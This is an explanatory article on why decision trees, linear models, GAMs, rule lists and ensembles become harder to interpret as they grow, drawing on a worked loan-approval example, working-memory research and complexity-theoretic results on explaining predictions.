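# Why transparent-by-design models stop being interpretable as they grow, and what that means for simple models

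## What transparent-by-design models are and how their size is counted

A transparent-by-design model is a statistical or machine-learning model that people can understand by reading its rules, coefficients or curves, without a separate explanation tool. Short decision trees and simple linear formulas are the standard examples. Institutions often use such models when they have to account for decisions that affect people. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reports that the credit-scoring company FICO trains its models with logistic regression, a linear method, and gives interpretability as a motive. *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* (2015) notes that many medical risk scores are simple enough for a doctor to calculate by hand during a visit.

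A black-box model, by contrast, has internals that are secret or too complicated for a person to understand. Its users usually depend on post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training to account for the model's output.

Researchers usually call a model transparent only if it is small. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, find no universal consensus on what makes a model interpretable, but general agreement that rules, scores, regressions and trees are comprehensible as long as they have few parameters. How many parameters count as few depends on the type of model and on what a person is supposed to understand about it.

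### One loan decision in several models

Suppose a lender has records of past loans and wants to predict whether a new applicant will repay. The records hold three features, or input variables: yearly income, the share of income that goes on debt, and the number of missed payments in the past two years. Training sets the numbers in a model, called its parameters, so that the predictions fit the records. The new applicant earns 40,000, spends 30 per cent of it on debt and has missed one payment.

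A linear model multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results:

score = 1.0 + 0.02 × income in thousands − 0.03 × debt share in per cent − 0.4 × missed payments

The applicant scores 1.0 + 0.8 − 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. If the lender grants loans at any score above zero, the applicant gets one. Each coefficient is the same for every applicant, so another thousand in income adds 0.02 to the score no matter how much the applicant owes.

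A scoring system is a linear model with small whole-number points. Its users only have to add, subtract and multiply a few numbers, which *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Interpretable Classification* (2013) gives as one reason these systems are popular. The lender's version might give 2 points for an income of 35,000 or more and subtract 2 for a debt share above 40 per cent and 1 for each missed payment, with a pass mark of 1. The applicant gets 2 points for income and loses 1 for a missed payment, which leaves 1 point, just enough to pass.

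A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces each coefficient of a linear model with a curve. Its basic form is f(X) = α + f₁(X₁) + … + fₙ(Xₙ), where α is a constant and each f is a function of a single feature. The income curve might rise steeply up to 50,000 and then flatten, which a single coefficient cannot express. To make a prediction, a reader finds the curve's height at the applicant's value on each of the three charts and adds the heights to α. A linear model is a GAM in which every curve is a straight line, and a scoring system is a special case of a linear model, so *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) places all three in one nested family.

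A decision tree is a branching series of tests. The lender's tree might start with missed payments, and the lender refuses anyone with two or more. For everyone else, the next test is whether their debt share exceeds 40 per cent. Applicants at or below that figure get the loan. Those above it get the loan only if their income is at least 60,000, which is the last test. The end points of the branches are called leaves, and the applicant reaches one after two tests.

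A rule list expresses such decisions as if-then rules in a fixed order:

- If missed payments are two or more, refuse.
- Otherwise, if the debt share is at most 40 per cent, grant.
- Otherwise, if income is at least 60,000, grant.
- Otherwise, refuse.

The order of the rules is essential because the second rule alone would grant a loan to someone with five missed payments. A rule set has no order, and an applicant who satisfies any one of its rules gets the loan. Two rules are enough here. The first requires fewer than two missed payments and a debt share of at most 40 per cent, and the second requires fewer than two missed payments and an income of at least 60,000.

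The tree, the list and the set agree on every possible applicant. In all three, the features interact, because income affects the answer only for applicants with high debts. The linear model and the basic GAM have no interactions. Extended GAMs include some, but typically only a few, each between two features.

Two black-box models could do the same job. A tree ensemble might train 500 trees, each on a different part of the records, and output their majority vote. A neural network passes the features through layers of units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed function to it. With three inputs, two layers of 50 units and one output, the network has 2,801 parameters, and a loan officer could not say what any one of them means. The difference between transparent and black-box models is a matter of degree. In *Principles and Practice of Explainable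 Machine Learning*, Belle and Papantonis (2020) accept that an ensemble of very few trees may still be transparent, and that a person could simulate a network with no layers between input and output, but they add that the models used in practice are rarely so small.

### What counts as size

Researchers measure model size in different units. *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* (2014) defines "model size" as the number of coefficients in a linear model, leaves in a tree, or rules in a rule-based model. Other researchers count a tree's internal tests, as in *Probabilistic Dataset Reconstruction from Interpretable Models* (2023), or add up the conditions across all rules. The loan models have the following sizes.

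| Model | Usual counts | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Features with a nonzero coefficient | 3 |
| Scoring system | Nonzero point values | 3 |
| GAM | Curves, two-feature terms, complexity of each curve | 3 curves |
| Decision tree | Leaves, internal tests, depth (tests on the longest path) | 4 leaves, 3 tests, depth 3 |
| Rule list | Rules, conditions per rule | 3 rules and a default, 1 condition each |
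| Rule set | Rules, conditions per rule | 2 rules, 2 conditions each |
| Tree ensemble | Trees, depth of each tree | 500 trees |
| Neural network | Parameters, layers | 2,801 parameters |

The tree has four leaves and the rule set has two rules, but they make identical decisions. Comparing counts across model types is therefore of little use for judging which model is easier to read. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen transparent methods on 216 datasets and concluded that interpretability is not objectively comparable across model classes. It used structural proxies instead, such as sparsity for linear models and size for trees.

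Sparsity is the property of having few features, rules or nonzero parameters in use. Some training methods put a price on it directly. The method called SLIM, which builds scoring systems, looks for the whole-number coefficients w that minimise

share of training cases classified wrongly + λ‖w‖₀ + ε‖w‖₁

as Vidal and Ferry set it out. The term ‖w‖₀ is the number of nonzero coefficients, and λ is the price of each. With λ at 0.01, another feature is worth including only if it lowers the error rate by more than one percentage point. The last term adds up the absolute sizes of the coefficients. Its weight ε is tiny, and it serves to break ties, so that points of 1 and 2 win over points of 10 and 20. The size of the numbers can matter to readers as well: *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) treats the complexity of a linear model as growing with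 both the number and the magnitude of its nonzero parameters.

Even for one type of model, how to count size and where to set the limit are partly matters of judgement. The size of a boosted tree ensemble, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, can be measured by the number of trees, the depth of each tree, or both. *Learning Interpretable Models Using Uncertainty Oracles* (2019) gives this example and adds that some people might call a tree of depth 15 interpretable while others would stop at 10. With two branches at every test, a tree of depth 10 can have 1,024 leaves, and one of depth 15 can have 32,768.

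Models also differ in whether more data makes them bigger. In a parametric model, the designer fixes the form of the equation and the number of parameters, and training only sets their values. The linear loan model has four parameters, counting the constant, whether the lender has a hundred records or ten million. The neural network is also parametric, with 2,801 parameters, so a parametric model isn't necessarily small. A tree without a size limit, by contrast, can keep splitting until it fits any finite dataset perfectly (Räz 2022, *ML Interpretability*). In the extreme case, it has one leaf for every past borrower. The usual training procedure therefore grows the tree to a set size and then prunes it, which leaves fewer leaves but a somewhat worse fit. GAMs can be of either kind, because a curve may follow a formula with a set number of parameters or take whatever smooth shape fits the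 data.

A model's size is also separate from the number of features in the data. Räz observes that a person may be able to understand a small tree even when the dataset has many features, because the features the tree doesn't use have no effect on its predictions. The same holds for a linear model with few nonzero coefficients.

### Three senses of transparency

Lipton divides transparency into three properties. A model as a whole is simulatable if a person can take its input and parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model, for example, provably converges to a unique solution, but there was no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks when Lipton wrote.

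The loan tree as it stands is simulatable and decomposable, and its training is easy to describe. The standard procedure tries every feature and threshold, keeps the split that fits the records best, and repeats the search inside each branch. The tree's training is less transparent than the linear model's, because choosing one split at a time often misses the best tree overall.

Small changes to the example show that a model can have some of these properties without the others. If the lender buys anonymised data, the first test might become "variable 17 is above 0.42". Anyone can still trace an applicant through the four-leaf tree by hand, but nobody can say what the tests mean, so the tree is simulatable without being decomposable. If the lender instead keeps plain features, adds more of them and lets the tree grow to 1,024 leaves, each test is as readable as before, but no one can contemplate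 the entire tree at once. The training procedure is the same in both cases, so it is just as easy to describe for the large tree. If a vendor supplied the four-leaf tree but kept its training method secret, the tree would be readable but its training would be opaque.

The 1,024-leaf tree also shows a problem with the idea of simulatability. If the tree is balanced, each applicant goes through only ten tests, which takes a minute to follow. Lipton noticed that a tree's total size can grow much faster than the length of the path from root to leaf, and suggested two subtypes of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and one based on the computation needed for a prediction.

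Later surveys changed Lipton's scheme. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, arrange the three as nested levels, in which every simulatable model is also decomposable and every decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent. The anonymised tree would not count as simulatable under this arrangement, because they also require the features to be understandable. They also apply algorithmic transparency to how a model turns an input into an output, whereas Lipton applied it to training. Researchers who use different definitions can therefore disagree about whether a model is "transparent" even when they agree on every fact about it.

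### The claim and its readings

Lipton argues that "neither linear models, rule-based systems, nor decision trees are intrinsically interpretable". He starts from simulatability, which requires that a person can work through the model in a reasonable time. What counts as reasonable is subjective, but human cognition is limited, so the room for disagreement spans perhaps only several orders of magnitude. A model of any of these types can grow past that range. He concludes that very high-dimensional linear models, unwieldy rule lists and deep trees could all be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network. The comparison depends on the size of the particular models, and Lipton accepts that linear models have an advantage in algorithmic transparency.

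Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe how transparency declines in stages as a model grows. A tree that a person can manage, with few and familiar features, is simulatable. Once it is too large for a person to run through in full, it is merely decomposable. If it grows further and the relations between its features become complex, only algorithmic transparency remains. They describe similar stages for linear models, rules and GAMs, while tree ensembles and multi-layer neural networks reach none of the three levels. Belle and Papantonis describe nearly the same stages for trees, but attribute the last one to complex feature relations and not to further growth. Readers lose track of different types of model in different ways.

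Räz sees no need to say where "small" ends, because interpretability can decrease gradually as a tree grows. A textbook chapter, *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, instead defines intrinsic interpretability as what a designer achieves by restricting a model's complexity. This makes it almost true by definition that models stop being intrinsically interpretable as they grow. The claim is more informative when it covers whole families of models, such as all trees or all linear formulas.

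The claim is also ambiguous about what people stop understanding. If it is about whole models, it means that beyond some size nobody can keep the whole model in mind and predict how it will treat different inputs. Räz calls this kind of understanding functional interpretability. A credit officer who has it could say which kinds of applicants the lender's tree rejects, but that is hard with 1,024 leaves.

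Applied to single predictions, the claim that transparent models stop being interpretable as they grow means that beyond some size nobody can follow why a particular applicant got a particular answer. Size is then the length of the path through a tree or the number of terms in a linear model's sum. A large decision tree does far better by this measure than when the whole model is counted, but a linear model gains much less. With 500 nonzero coefficients, a prediction can involve up to 500 terms, so one decision may take as much reading as the entire formula.

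The claim can also mean that larger transparent models stop helping people with the tasks they wanted transparency for. A refused loan applicant may want to know what to change, while an auditor may want to know whether the lender treats debt consistently. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues include the audience in their definition of explainability for similar reasons. An analyst might find a mistake in one curve of a 40-curve GAM without understanding the other 39. Conversely, a model that fits on a card is little help if it predicts poorly, though how often small models do so is disputed. Counting leaves or coefficients can't show whether a model is useful, because that depends on what people manage to do with it, which has to be tested in experiments with people.

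## How each kind of model becomes hard to follow as it grows

The lender's models are easy to follow because they are small. Enlarging them step by step shows what makes each type hard to follow.

### Trees and rule lists

A decision tree with two branches at every test has at most 2ᵈ leaves at depth d, and always one fewer test than leaves. A tree of depth 3 has at most 8 leaves and 7 tests, which fit on an index card. A tree of depth 10 can have 1,024 leaves and 1,023 tests. A loan officer explaining one refusal from a tree that size reads only ten of the tests, less than 1 per cent of them.

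A reader learns little about other applicants from those ten tests. Räz points out that a tree's behaviour in one region of its inputs can't be inferred from its behaviour in another, whereas a linear model responds in the same way everywhere. In the lender's large tree, the threshold for debt might be 40 per cent in one branch and 55 per cent in another, and a higher income could help some applicants and hurt others. Suppose a refused applicant asks what would have happened with one fewer missed payment. If the first test is about missed payments, the change may send the applicant into the other half of the tree, with up to 512 leaves and a different series of questions. Tracing the new path is easy, but describing all the applicants the tree accepts is much harder. If half of the leaves grant a loan, a full description takes 512 rules with up to ten conditions each.

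Depth only sets an upper limit on a tree's size. If every test has a branch that ends in a leaf, a tree of depth 10 has just 11 leaves. Such a tree is a rule list, because each test either gives the prediction or leads to the next test. Each rule in the list is short but depends on all the rules above it. The 30th rule, for example, applies only when the first 29 don't, so the list is harder to follow than it looks.

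If every rule has one condition, the 30th rule applies only to people who fail the first 29 conditions and meet the 30th, so writing it out in full takes 30 conditions. Writing out all 30 rules this way takes 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465 conditions instead of 30, although some may be redundant. Rules with two conditions are harder still to follow. A person can fail such a rule on either condition or both, so knowing that 29 rules failed doesn't give a simple description of the people who remain. A long list is also awkward to edit because the rules apply in order, and deleting the fifth changes who reaches every later one.

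With a rule set, a loan officer can justify an approval by pointing to one rule that the applicant satisfies, but to justify a refusal the officer must show that the applicant satisfies none of the rules. If there are 30 rules, the longest explanations go to rejected applicants, who are also the most likely to ask for an explanation.

### Linear models and GAMs

A linear model grows more slowly, by one coefficient for each new feature, but with hundreds of terms it becomes harder to say what decided a case. The applicant from the loan example scored 0.5 and passed. If the lender adds 100 minor features and each takes 0.01 off this applicant's score, the total falls to −0.5 and the applicant is refused. No single new feature explains the refusal, and someone who saw only the three largest terms would expect the applicant to pass.

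Overlapping features cause a different problem. A coefficient gives the change in the score when one feature rises by one unit and all the others stay the same. Suppose the lender records both declared income, a, and income according to the tax office, b, in thousands. The two figures are nearly equal for almost everyone, so 3a − 2b, which equals a − 2(b − a), is close to a. For someone who declares 40 and has 40.5 on the tax record, 3a − 2b is 39.

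The lender's records give little reason to prefer the original 0.02a to 0.06a − 0.04b. The applicant gets 0.80 points from the first and 0.78 from the second. Depending on small chance variations in the data, training may produce either formula, or one with many other pairs of coefficients that add up to 0.02. A pay rise that lifts both figures by 10 adds 0.2 points under either formula, but a reader who sees the negative coefficient for tax-office income in 0.06a − 0.04b may conclude that the lender penalises people for earning more.

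Features have more chances to overlap as the model grows. Three features form 3 pairs, while 100 form 4,950, and a feature can also nearly match a combination of several others. Removing one of two overlapping features restores a sensible coefficient for the other, but which one to keep may be an arbitrary choice.

Räz would probably not count this as a failure to understand the model. Lipton raises a related objection, that linear models are sensitive to which variables the designer selects and how the designer prepares the data. Räz accepts that the problem is real but sees it as a problem with understanding the world through a model, not with understanding the model itself. On this view 0.06a − 0.04b is perfectly clear, since the score does fall if only the tax-office figure rises. The distinction is sound, but an auditor who understands the formula completely can still draw the wrong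 conclusion from its negative coefficient about how the lender treats people with higher incomes.

A GAM with 20 features has 20 curves, which a person can study one at a time. A reader needs only the income curve to see how income affects the prediction. Honegger (2018), in *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, observes that the curves can become arbitrarily complex, but that GAMs keep much of the interpretability of linear models because the features do not interact. The curves can still be misleading when features overlap, because one curve may rise too steeply while another falls to compensate.

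Adding interactions to a GAM quickly increases the number of charts. Twenty features form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, so a term for each pair brings the total from 20 charts to 210. Each new chart is a surface over two features, which Räz considers harder to plot and interpret than a single curve. Income now appears in one curve and 19 surfaces, so its effect depends on the values of all 19 other features. Terms for three features at a time would add another 1,140 functions, which can't be drawn as ordinary charts.

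### Tree ensembles

An ensemble of 100 trees of depth 3 has at most 800 leaves and 700 tests, fewer than a single tree of depth 10 can have. But scoring one applicant uses all 100 trees and up to 300 tests, 30 times the deep tree's maximum of 10. In a boosted ensemble, the score is the sum of 100 leaf values.

*Model Depth as Panacea and Obfuscator*, an online essay, uses an ensemble of this size as its example of a model that nobody could hold in their head, and names interaction as the main cause. If every tree had only one question, a reader could summarise the ensemble with one graph per feature, however many trees it had. A one-question tree about income adds one value below its threshold and another above it, so all the income trees together make a stepped curve. A thousand such trees on 20 features therefore reduce to at most 20 graphs, which is a GAM. Trees of depth 2 reduce to curves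 and two-feature surfaces. At depth 3, three features can combine on one path, so graphs of one or two features no longer summarise the ensemble.

Whether a model needs an interaction depends partly on the arithmetic that its designer chooses. The essay gives the following prices for gemstones:

| | Small | Big |
|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $300 |
| Blue | $200 | $600 |

A model that prices stones by adding effects starts at $100, adds $100 for blue and $200 for big, and then needs another $200 for stones that are both. A model that multiplies effects gets the same prices by doubling the $100 for blue and tripling it for big, with no interaction term. Some of the complexity of a large ensemble may therefore come from a poor choice of form, such as adding effects where multiplying them would be simpler.

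In one of the essay's simulations, the outcome is the sum of three hidden quantities, each of which depends on four coin flips through multiplication. An ensemble of 100 one-question trees missed the outcome by 2.94 on average. An ensemble of 100 trees of depth 3 missed it by 2.02, as did a formula with the right structure and only 15 parameters. The author invented the data to suit that formula and claims only to prove that such cases exist. The simulation shows that two models with very different numbers of parts can predict equally well, but not how common this is.

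### Why the number of parameters is a poor measure

Two models with the same number of parameters can differ in how easy they are to read. A linear model with 20 features has 21 parameters, counting the constant, and so does a neural network with three inputs (income, debt and missed payments), one layer of four units and one output. In the linear model, each coefficient belongs to one feature and has the same effect whatever the values of the other features. In the network, each unit combines all three inputs and the output then combines the four units, so no single parameter describes the effect of income.

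The parameter count can also exaggerate how hard a model is to follow. A GAM that stores each of its 20 curves as a table of 100 values has 2,000 parameters, but the reader looks at only 20 charts. Readers can also ignore any parameter set to zero, which is one reason for building sparse neural networks.

More useful counts depend on what the reader wants to know. For the enlarged models, the maximum numbers are as follows.

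| Model | To survey the whole model | To follow one prediction | To find the effect of one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, depth 3 | 7 tests, 8 leaves | 3 tests | Every test on that feature and the paths through it |
| Tree, depth 10 | 1,023 tests, 1,024 leaves | 10 tests | Every test on that feature and the paths through it |
| Rule list, 30 rules | 30 rules | 30 rules | The rules that use it and all earlier ones |
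| Linear model, 100 features | 100 coefficients | 100 terms | 1 coefficient |
| GAM, 20 features | 20 curves | 20 curve heights | 1 curve |
| GAM, 20 features and all pairs | 210 charts | 210 chart readings | 20 charts |
| Ensemble, 100 trees of depth 3 | 700 tests, 800 leaves | 300 tests | Tests in any of the 100 trees |

Except for the small tree, the deep tree is the easiest model to follow for a single prediction, but it makes the effect of any one feature hard to see. The linear model shows the effect of one feature clearly, provided its features don't overlap, but its single predictions are harder to follow. A lender who has to explain individual refusals could reasonably prefer the tree, and a regulator who wants to know how income affects decisions could prefer the linear model.

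Räz explains this difference by how people come to understand each type. They understand a linear model through the form of its equation. Once they see that it is a weighted sum, they know that each feature contributes separately and at a constant rate, and they can learn how the model behaves everywhere by changing an input at one point. They understand a tree through how it divides applicants into groups, starting with a drawing of the whole tree and then looking up the value at each leaf. They can still draw a tree that has more than two features, although they can't graph the function itself.

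A reader understands a GAM in two steps, first seeing from the equation that the features' effects add up, then seeing the shape of each effect in plots. Räz also examines multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS), a method that combines elements of linear models and trees. MARS builds a formula from pieces that stay at zero up to a threshold and then rise in a straight line, or that fall in a straight line to zero at the threshold and stay there. One piece could be the amount by which income exceeds 50,000. Multiplying pieces for different features gives interactions. A reader can group the formula's terms by how many features they contain and plot the simpler ones.

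The criterion that sets the size of MARS's final formula penalises both many variables and many splits. Räz finds no theoretical justification for any particular balance between the two penalties and regards the choice as pragmatic. Any attempt to give all models a single interpretability score faces the same difficulty.

Räz names four properties that make a model harder to understand: more inputs, a larger model, more complicated curves, and interactions that involve more features or take a more complex form. A model can be simpler in one of these ways and more complex in another. A GAM forbids interactions but allows almost any curve, while MARS allows some interactions but keeps its pieces simple. A limit on interactions alone would not be a good test of interpretability. Even a fairly small tree can combine three or more features, and Räz still considers it interpretable because the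 combination is just a sequence of yes-or-no decisions.

### Working memory and proposed cut-offs

Researchers who propose a maximum size often appeal to the limits of working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind while using it. The most familiar limit is seven items. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (Morra, Patella and Muscella, 2024) traces it to the psychologist George Miller, who noticed that people can tell apart about six or seven categories of a stimulus and can immediately recall about as many chunks, or meaningful units. Miller asked whether the match was more than a coincidence. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001) describes Miller's 1956 figure as more a rough estimate and a rhetorical device than a real limit.

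Cowan reviewed a wide range of memory experiments and found an average limit of about four chunks. He relied on cases where people could not rehearse the material or regroup it into larger units, for example because too much information arrived at once. *The Magical Mystery Four* gives a range of three to five meaningful items for young adults.

The number is still in dispute. Morra and colleagues ran five experiments to compare Cowan's limit with a rival theory that allows up to seven units. In one task, people learned to press a different key for each of nine visual features, such as red or square, and then responded to figures that combined several features. In another, they saw a set of coloured squares and judged whether one had changed colour. The estimated capacity was one unit higher in the key-pressing task than in the colour task with a brief display. Morra and colleagues concluded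 that both tasks draw on the same capacity, but that the colour task uses one unit for the procedure. If that is right, someone who works through a model from memory needs capacity for the instructions as well as the values.

Estimates also vary with the material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* cites experiments in which people retained about eight digits, nearly six concrete words, four to five colours, and only one or two shaded cubes. The number of items people can hold may not be fixed. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes a continuing debate between theories that memory has a set number of slots and theories that people can store any number of items, but each less precisely as the number rises. The second kind would fit a gradual loss of understanding better than a sharp cut-off.

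These experiments are a weak basis for limiting the size of models. They mostly measure what people remember after the material has disappeared, whereas a loan officer can keep the model on the desk. One result may still apply to someone who uses a model from memory. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) gave people word lists of different lengths and tested them on one word at a time. As the lists got longer, people more often confused the correct word with another from the same list, but they very rarely chose a word from outside it. Someone who has learned a long scoring system might likewise remember the features and the point values but mix up which belongs to which.

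An experiment on interactions comes closer to the task of reading a model. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Halford, Baker and colleagues asked people to interpret graphs of statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on the others. They chose these problems because the variables have to be considered together, so the task is hard to split into smaller ones. According to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a news report on the study, the participants were 30 academics used to interpreting this type of data. They saw graphs of two to five invented variables and completed sentences to match the graphs.

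Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and with five-way interactions the answers were no better than chance. University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) quotes one comment on the four-way problems: "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". Halford and colleagues concluded that four variables are at the limit of what people can process together.

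This limit applies to variables that a person has to relate to one another all at once. It doesn't prevent someone from understanding a linear model with five features, because each term in a sum makes sense without the others. GAM terms and ensembles that combine many features are harder to understand because of it. A deep tree is an intermediate case. A path with ten tests on ten different features describes a ten-way interaction, but a reader can follow the tests one at a time. The limit applies only when the reader tries to understand how the ten features jointly determine the outcome.

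Honegger draws the line much lower. He suggests that a person of normal cognition can take in a linear regression with at most two variables, or a decision tree with a maximum depth of 2 and four leaves. (He writes "dependent variables" but evidently means inputs.) By that standard, the lender's three-feature formula is too large, and so is its tree, which has four leaves but a depth of 3. Honegger refers to the limits of short-term memory only in general terms, and the experiments in his thesis don't test these numbers because they compare explanation methods for black-box models. His limits are also stricter than the memory research implies, since even Cowan's estimate is about four chunks.

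*Inherently Interpretable Models*, a set of teaching slides from SLDS LMU in Munich, lists very deep trees and linear models with many features and interactions among the models that are hard to interpret, but gives no cutoff for depth or number of features.

### Chunks, names and paper

The capacity limits apply to chunks, and a chunk can contain a lot. Gilchrist (2015), in *How should we measure chunks?*, gives the example of AWOLNASAMIA. Someone who knows the acronyms AWOL, NASA and MIA has to remember three units instead of eleven letters. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes an experiment in which people could not silently rehearse what they had read. They recalled about three chunks, whether these were single words or pairs they had learned well beforehand, so they remembered about twice as many words when given pairs.

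Chunks can also contain other chunks. Linhares, Chada and Aranha (2011), in *The Emergence of Miller's Magic Number on a Sparse Distributed Memory*, mention paragraphs made up of phrases, which are made up of words, which are made up of letters. A large model could be organised the same way. Suppose the first three levels of a tree of depth 10 sort applicants into eight familiar groups, such as students, pensioners and the newly self-employed. Each group then has its own tree of depth 7, with up to 128 leaves. An officer could learn the eight groups first and study the details of one when needed. The officer would understand the overall plan and a few parts well without keeping all 1,024 leaves in mind.

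The benefit depends on whether the model's structure matches ideas that people already have. Standard training chooses splits that reduce errors, so the upper levels of a tree may produce groups that no lender has a name for. Halford and colleagues used unfamiliar problems to prevent chunking. A credit officer who has long known that high debt is more dangerous at low incomes may treat that interaction as a single fact, and could perhaps cope with more variables than the academics in that study.

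Even very short models need good names, as the lender's tree with anonymised data showed. Honegger makes the same objection to engineered features. A formula with two inputs would pass his size limit, but one of them might be the logarithm of debt divided by the square root of account age, which has no obvious meaning. Designers may use such features to keep a model small. Räz reports Lipton's argument that linear models often need heavily prepared features to match the accuracy of more complex models, and that this preparation may make the linear models less interpretable. A designer can thus shorten a model by moving complexity into its inputs, but none of the usual counts include that complexity.

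People have to remember much less when they work on paper. An officer can tick off 30 rules on a printed sheet, and anyone adding up a 20-item scoring system only has to remember the running total. So the seven-item and four-item limits hardly matter for working out a single prediction. Working on paper helps less with understanding how several features work together. The academics in the experiment by Halford and colleagues had graphs to work from and still did no better than chance with five variables.

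Software can store a large tree and help relate its parts. For example, a program can list every leaf of a 1,024-leaf tree that refuses applicants with incomes above 60,000, or check whether a higher debt share ever turns a refusal into a loan. The answers can be exact because they come from the tree's own rules, whereas many post-hoc explanations only approximate the model. But the loan officer learns the answer to only one question at a time, and has to think of the right questions to ask.

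## What complexity theory says about explaining large models

Software can answer questions about a tree with 1,024 leaves, but only if the calculation finishes in reasonable time. Computational complexity theory studies how the time a program needs grows with the size of its input. Since 2020, researchers have used it to compare types of model, counting one type as more interpretable than another if explaining its outputs takes less computation.

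### How computing cost grows

A program runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of its input size n, such as n² or n³. If the power is two, a model twice as large takes about four times as long. Other programs need about 2ⁿ steps, so each additional feature doubles the work. For 100 features, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. Theorists therefore roughly define an easy problem as one that a program can solve in polynomial time.

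The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, even if finding one may take much longer. In the subset-sum problem, for example, the computer must decide whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to a target. Checking one selection takes only simple addition, but a list of 100 numbers allows about 10³⁰ selections. Subset-sum is NP-complete, which means that a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most theorists believe that none exists. The hardness results below depend on this assumption or similar ones. The class coNP contains the problems for which a computer can quickly check a counterexample, and so confirm the answer "no".

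The next class up is Σ₂ᵖ. For its hardest problems, even checking a proposed solution is as hard as the hardest problems in coNP, so a program may have to search a huge number of candidates and do a long calculation for each. Counting problems have their own class, #P, and theorists believe its hardest problems are harder still.

### Two questions about a prediction

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) were the first to propose measuring a model's interpretability by how hard it is to answer particular questions about its output for a given input. They treat a model as a function that takes n yes-or-no features, written as ones and zeros, and returns a one or a zero.

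The minimum-change question is how few features have to change to flip the output. The sufficient-reason question is which set of input values fixes the output whatever the other inputs are, and the smallest such set is usually the most informative. Barceló and colleagues illustrate both with an imaginary journal that rejects papers automatically. For a rejected paper, a minimum change might be a better motivation and two fewer formulas. A sufficient reason might be that the paper has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, because the journal rejects every such paper.

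### Redundant tests in tree paths

The obvious explanation of a decision tree's prediction is the path from the root to the leaf. The path is always a sufficient reason, but it can include tests that the explanation doesn't need. Suppose a model returns 1 if x₁ or x₂ is 1. One tree for this model tests x₁ first, returns 1 if x₁ is 1, and otherwise tests x₂. For the input x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, the path includes both features, but x₂ = 1 alone guarantees the output. A tree that tests x₂ first has the same problem for the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, so every tree for this model has a path that includes an unneeded feature.

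The lender's four-leaf tree has this problem too. It refuses an applicant with one missed payment, a debt share of 50 per cent and an income of 40,000. The path to that refusal has three conditions: fewer than two missed payments, a debt share above 40 per cent and an income below 60,000. The last two are enough for a refusal, because the tree also refuses everyone with two or more missed payments. A letter that listed the whole path would wrongly include having few missed payments among the reasons.

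A path in a decision tree can be arbitrarily longer than the shortest reason for the answer. If a model returns 1 when any of ten features is 1, its tree must have a path with ten tests on which the last test alone is enough to determine the answer. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) proved that for some functions even the smallest possible tree contains redundant tests, and that only a very restricted class of functions has trees without any. They also found redundancy in trees from several training algorithms, in textbook examples, and in trees that other researchers had optimised to be sparse. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) gives an example tree in which up to 60 per cent of the features on a path are redundant, and also reports redundancy in rule lists.

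For this reason, *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) treats the interpretability of decision trees as a misconception. That claim is too general, because Izza and colleagues' argument holds only if interpretability means having short explanations, as they assume. A person can still follow a redundant path to the right prediction, though an unnecessary condition may distract them, as when a physician attends to a symptom that played no part in a diagnosis.

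A program can also fix the fault in polynomial time. It starts with all the features on the path and tries to drop them one at a time. After each attempt, it removes the branches that contradict the remaining values and checks whether all the leaves it can still reach give the same prediction. If they do, the feature was redundant. Izza and colleagues report that this takes negligible time in practice.

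The result is irreducible (no feature can be dropped from it), but it may not be the smallest sufficient reason. Suppose a model returns 1 if x₁ is 1 or if x₂ and x₃ are both 1, and in the input being explained all three are 1. A program that drops x₁ first ends with x₂ and x₃, although x₁ alone is sufficient.

### Trees, linear models and neural networks compared

Barceló and colleagues call one type of model strictly more interpretable than another, with respect to a given question, if the question lies in some complexity class K₁ for the first and is at least as hard as every problem in K₂ for the second, where theorists believe that K₂ strictly contains K₁. They compared neural networks, linear models with a yes-or-no output, and a generalisation of decision trees in which branches may rejoin. Besides the two main questions, they asked how hard it is to check a proposed sufficient reason,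 and to count how many inputs get a "yes" once some features are fixed.

| Question | Trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes that flip the output | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a proposed sufficient reason | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Counting inputs that get a "yes" | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

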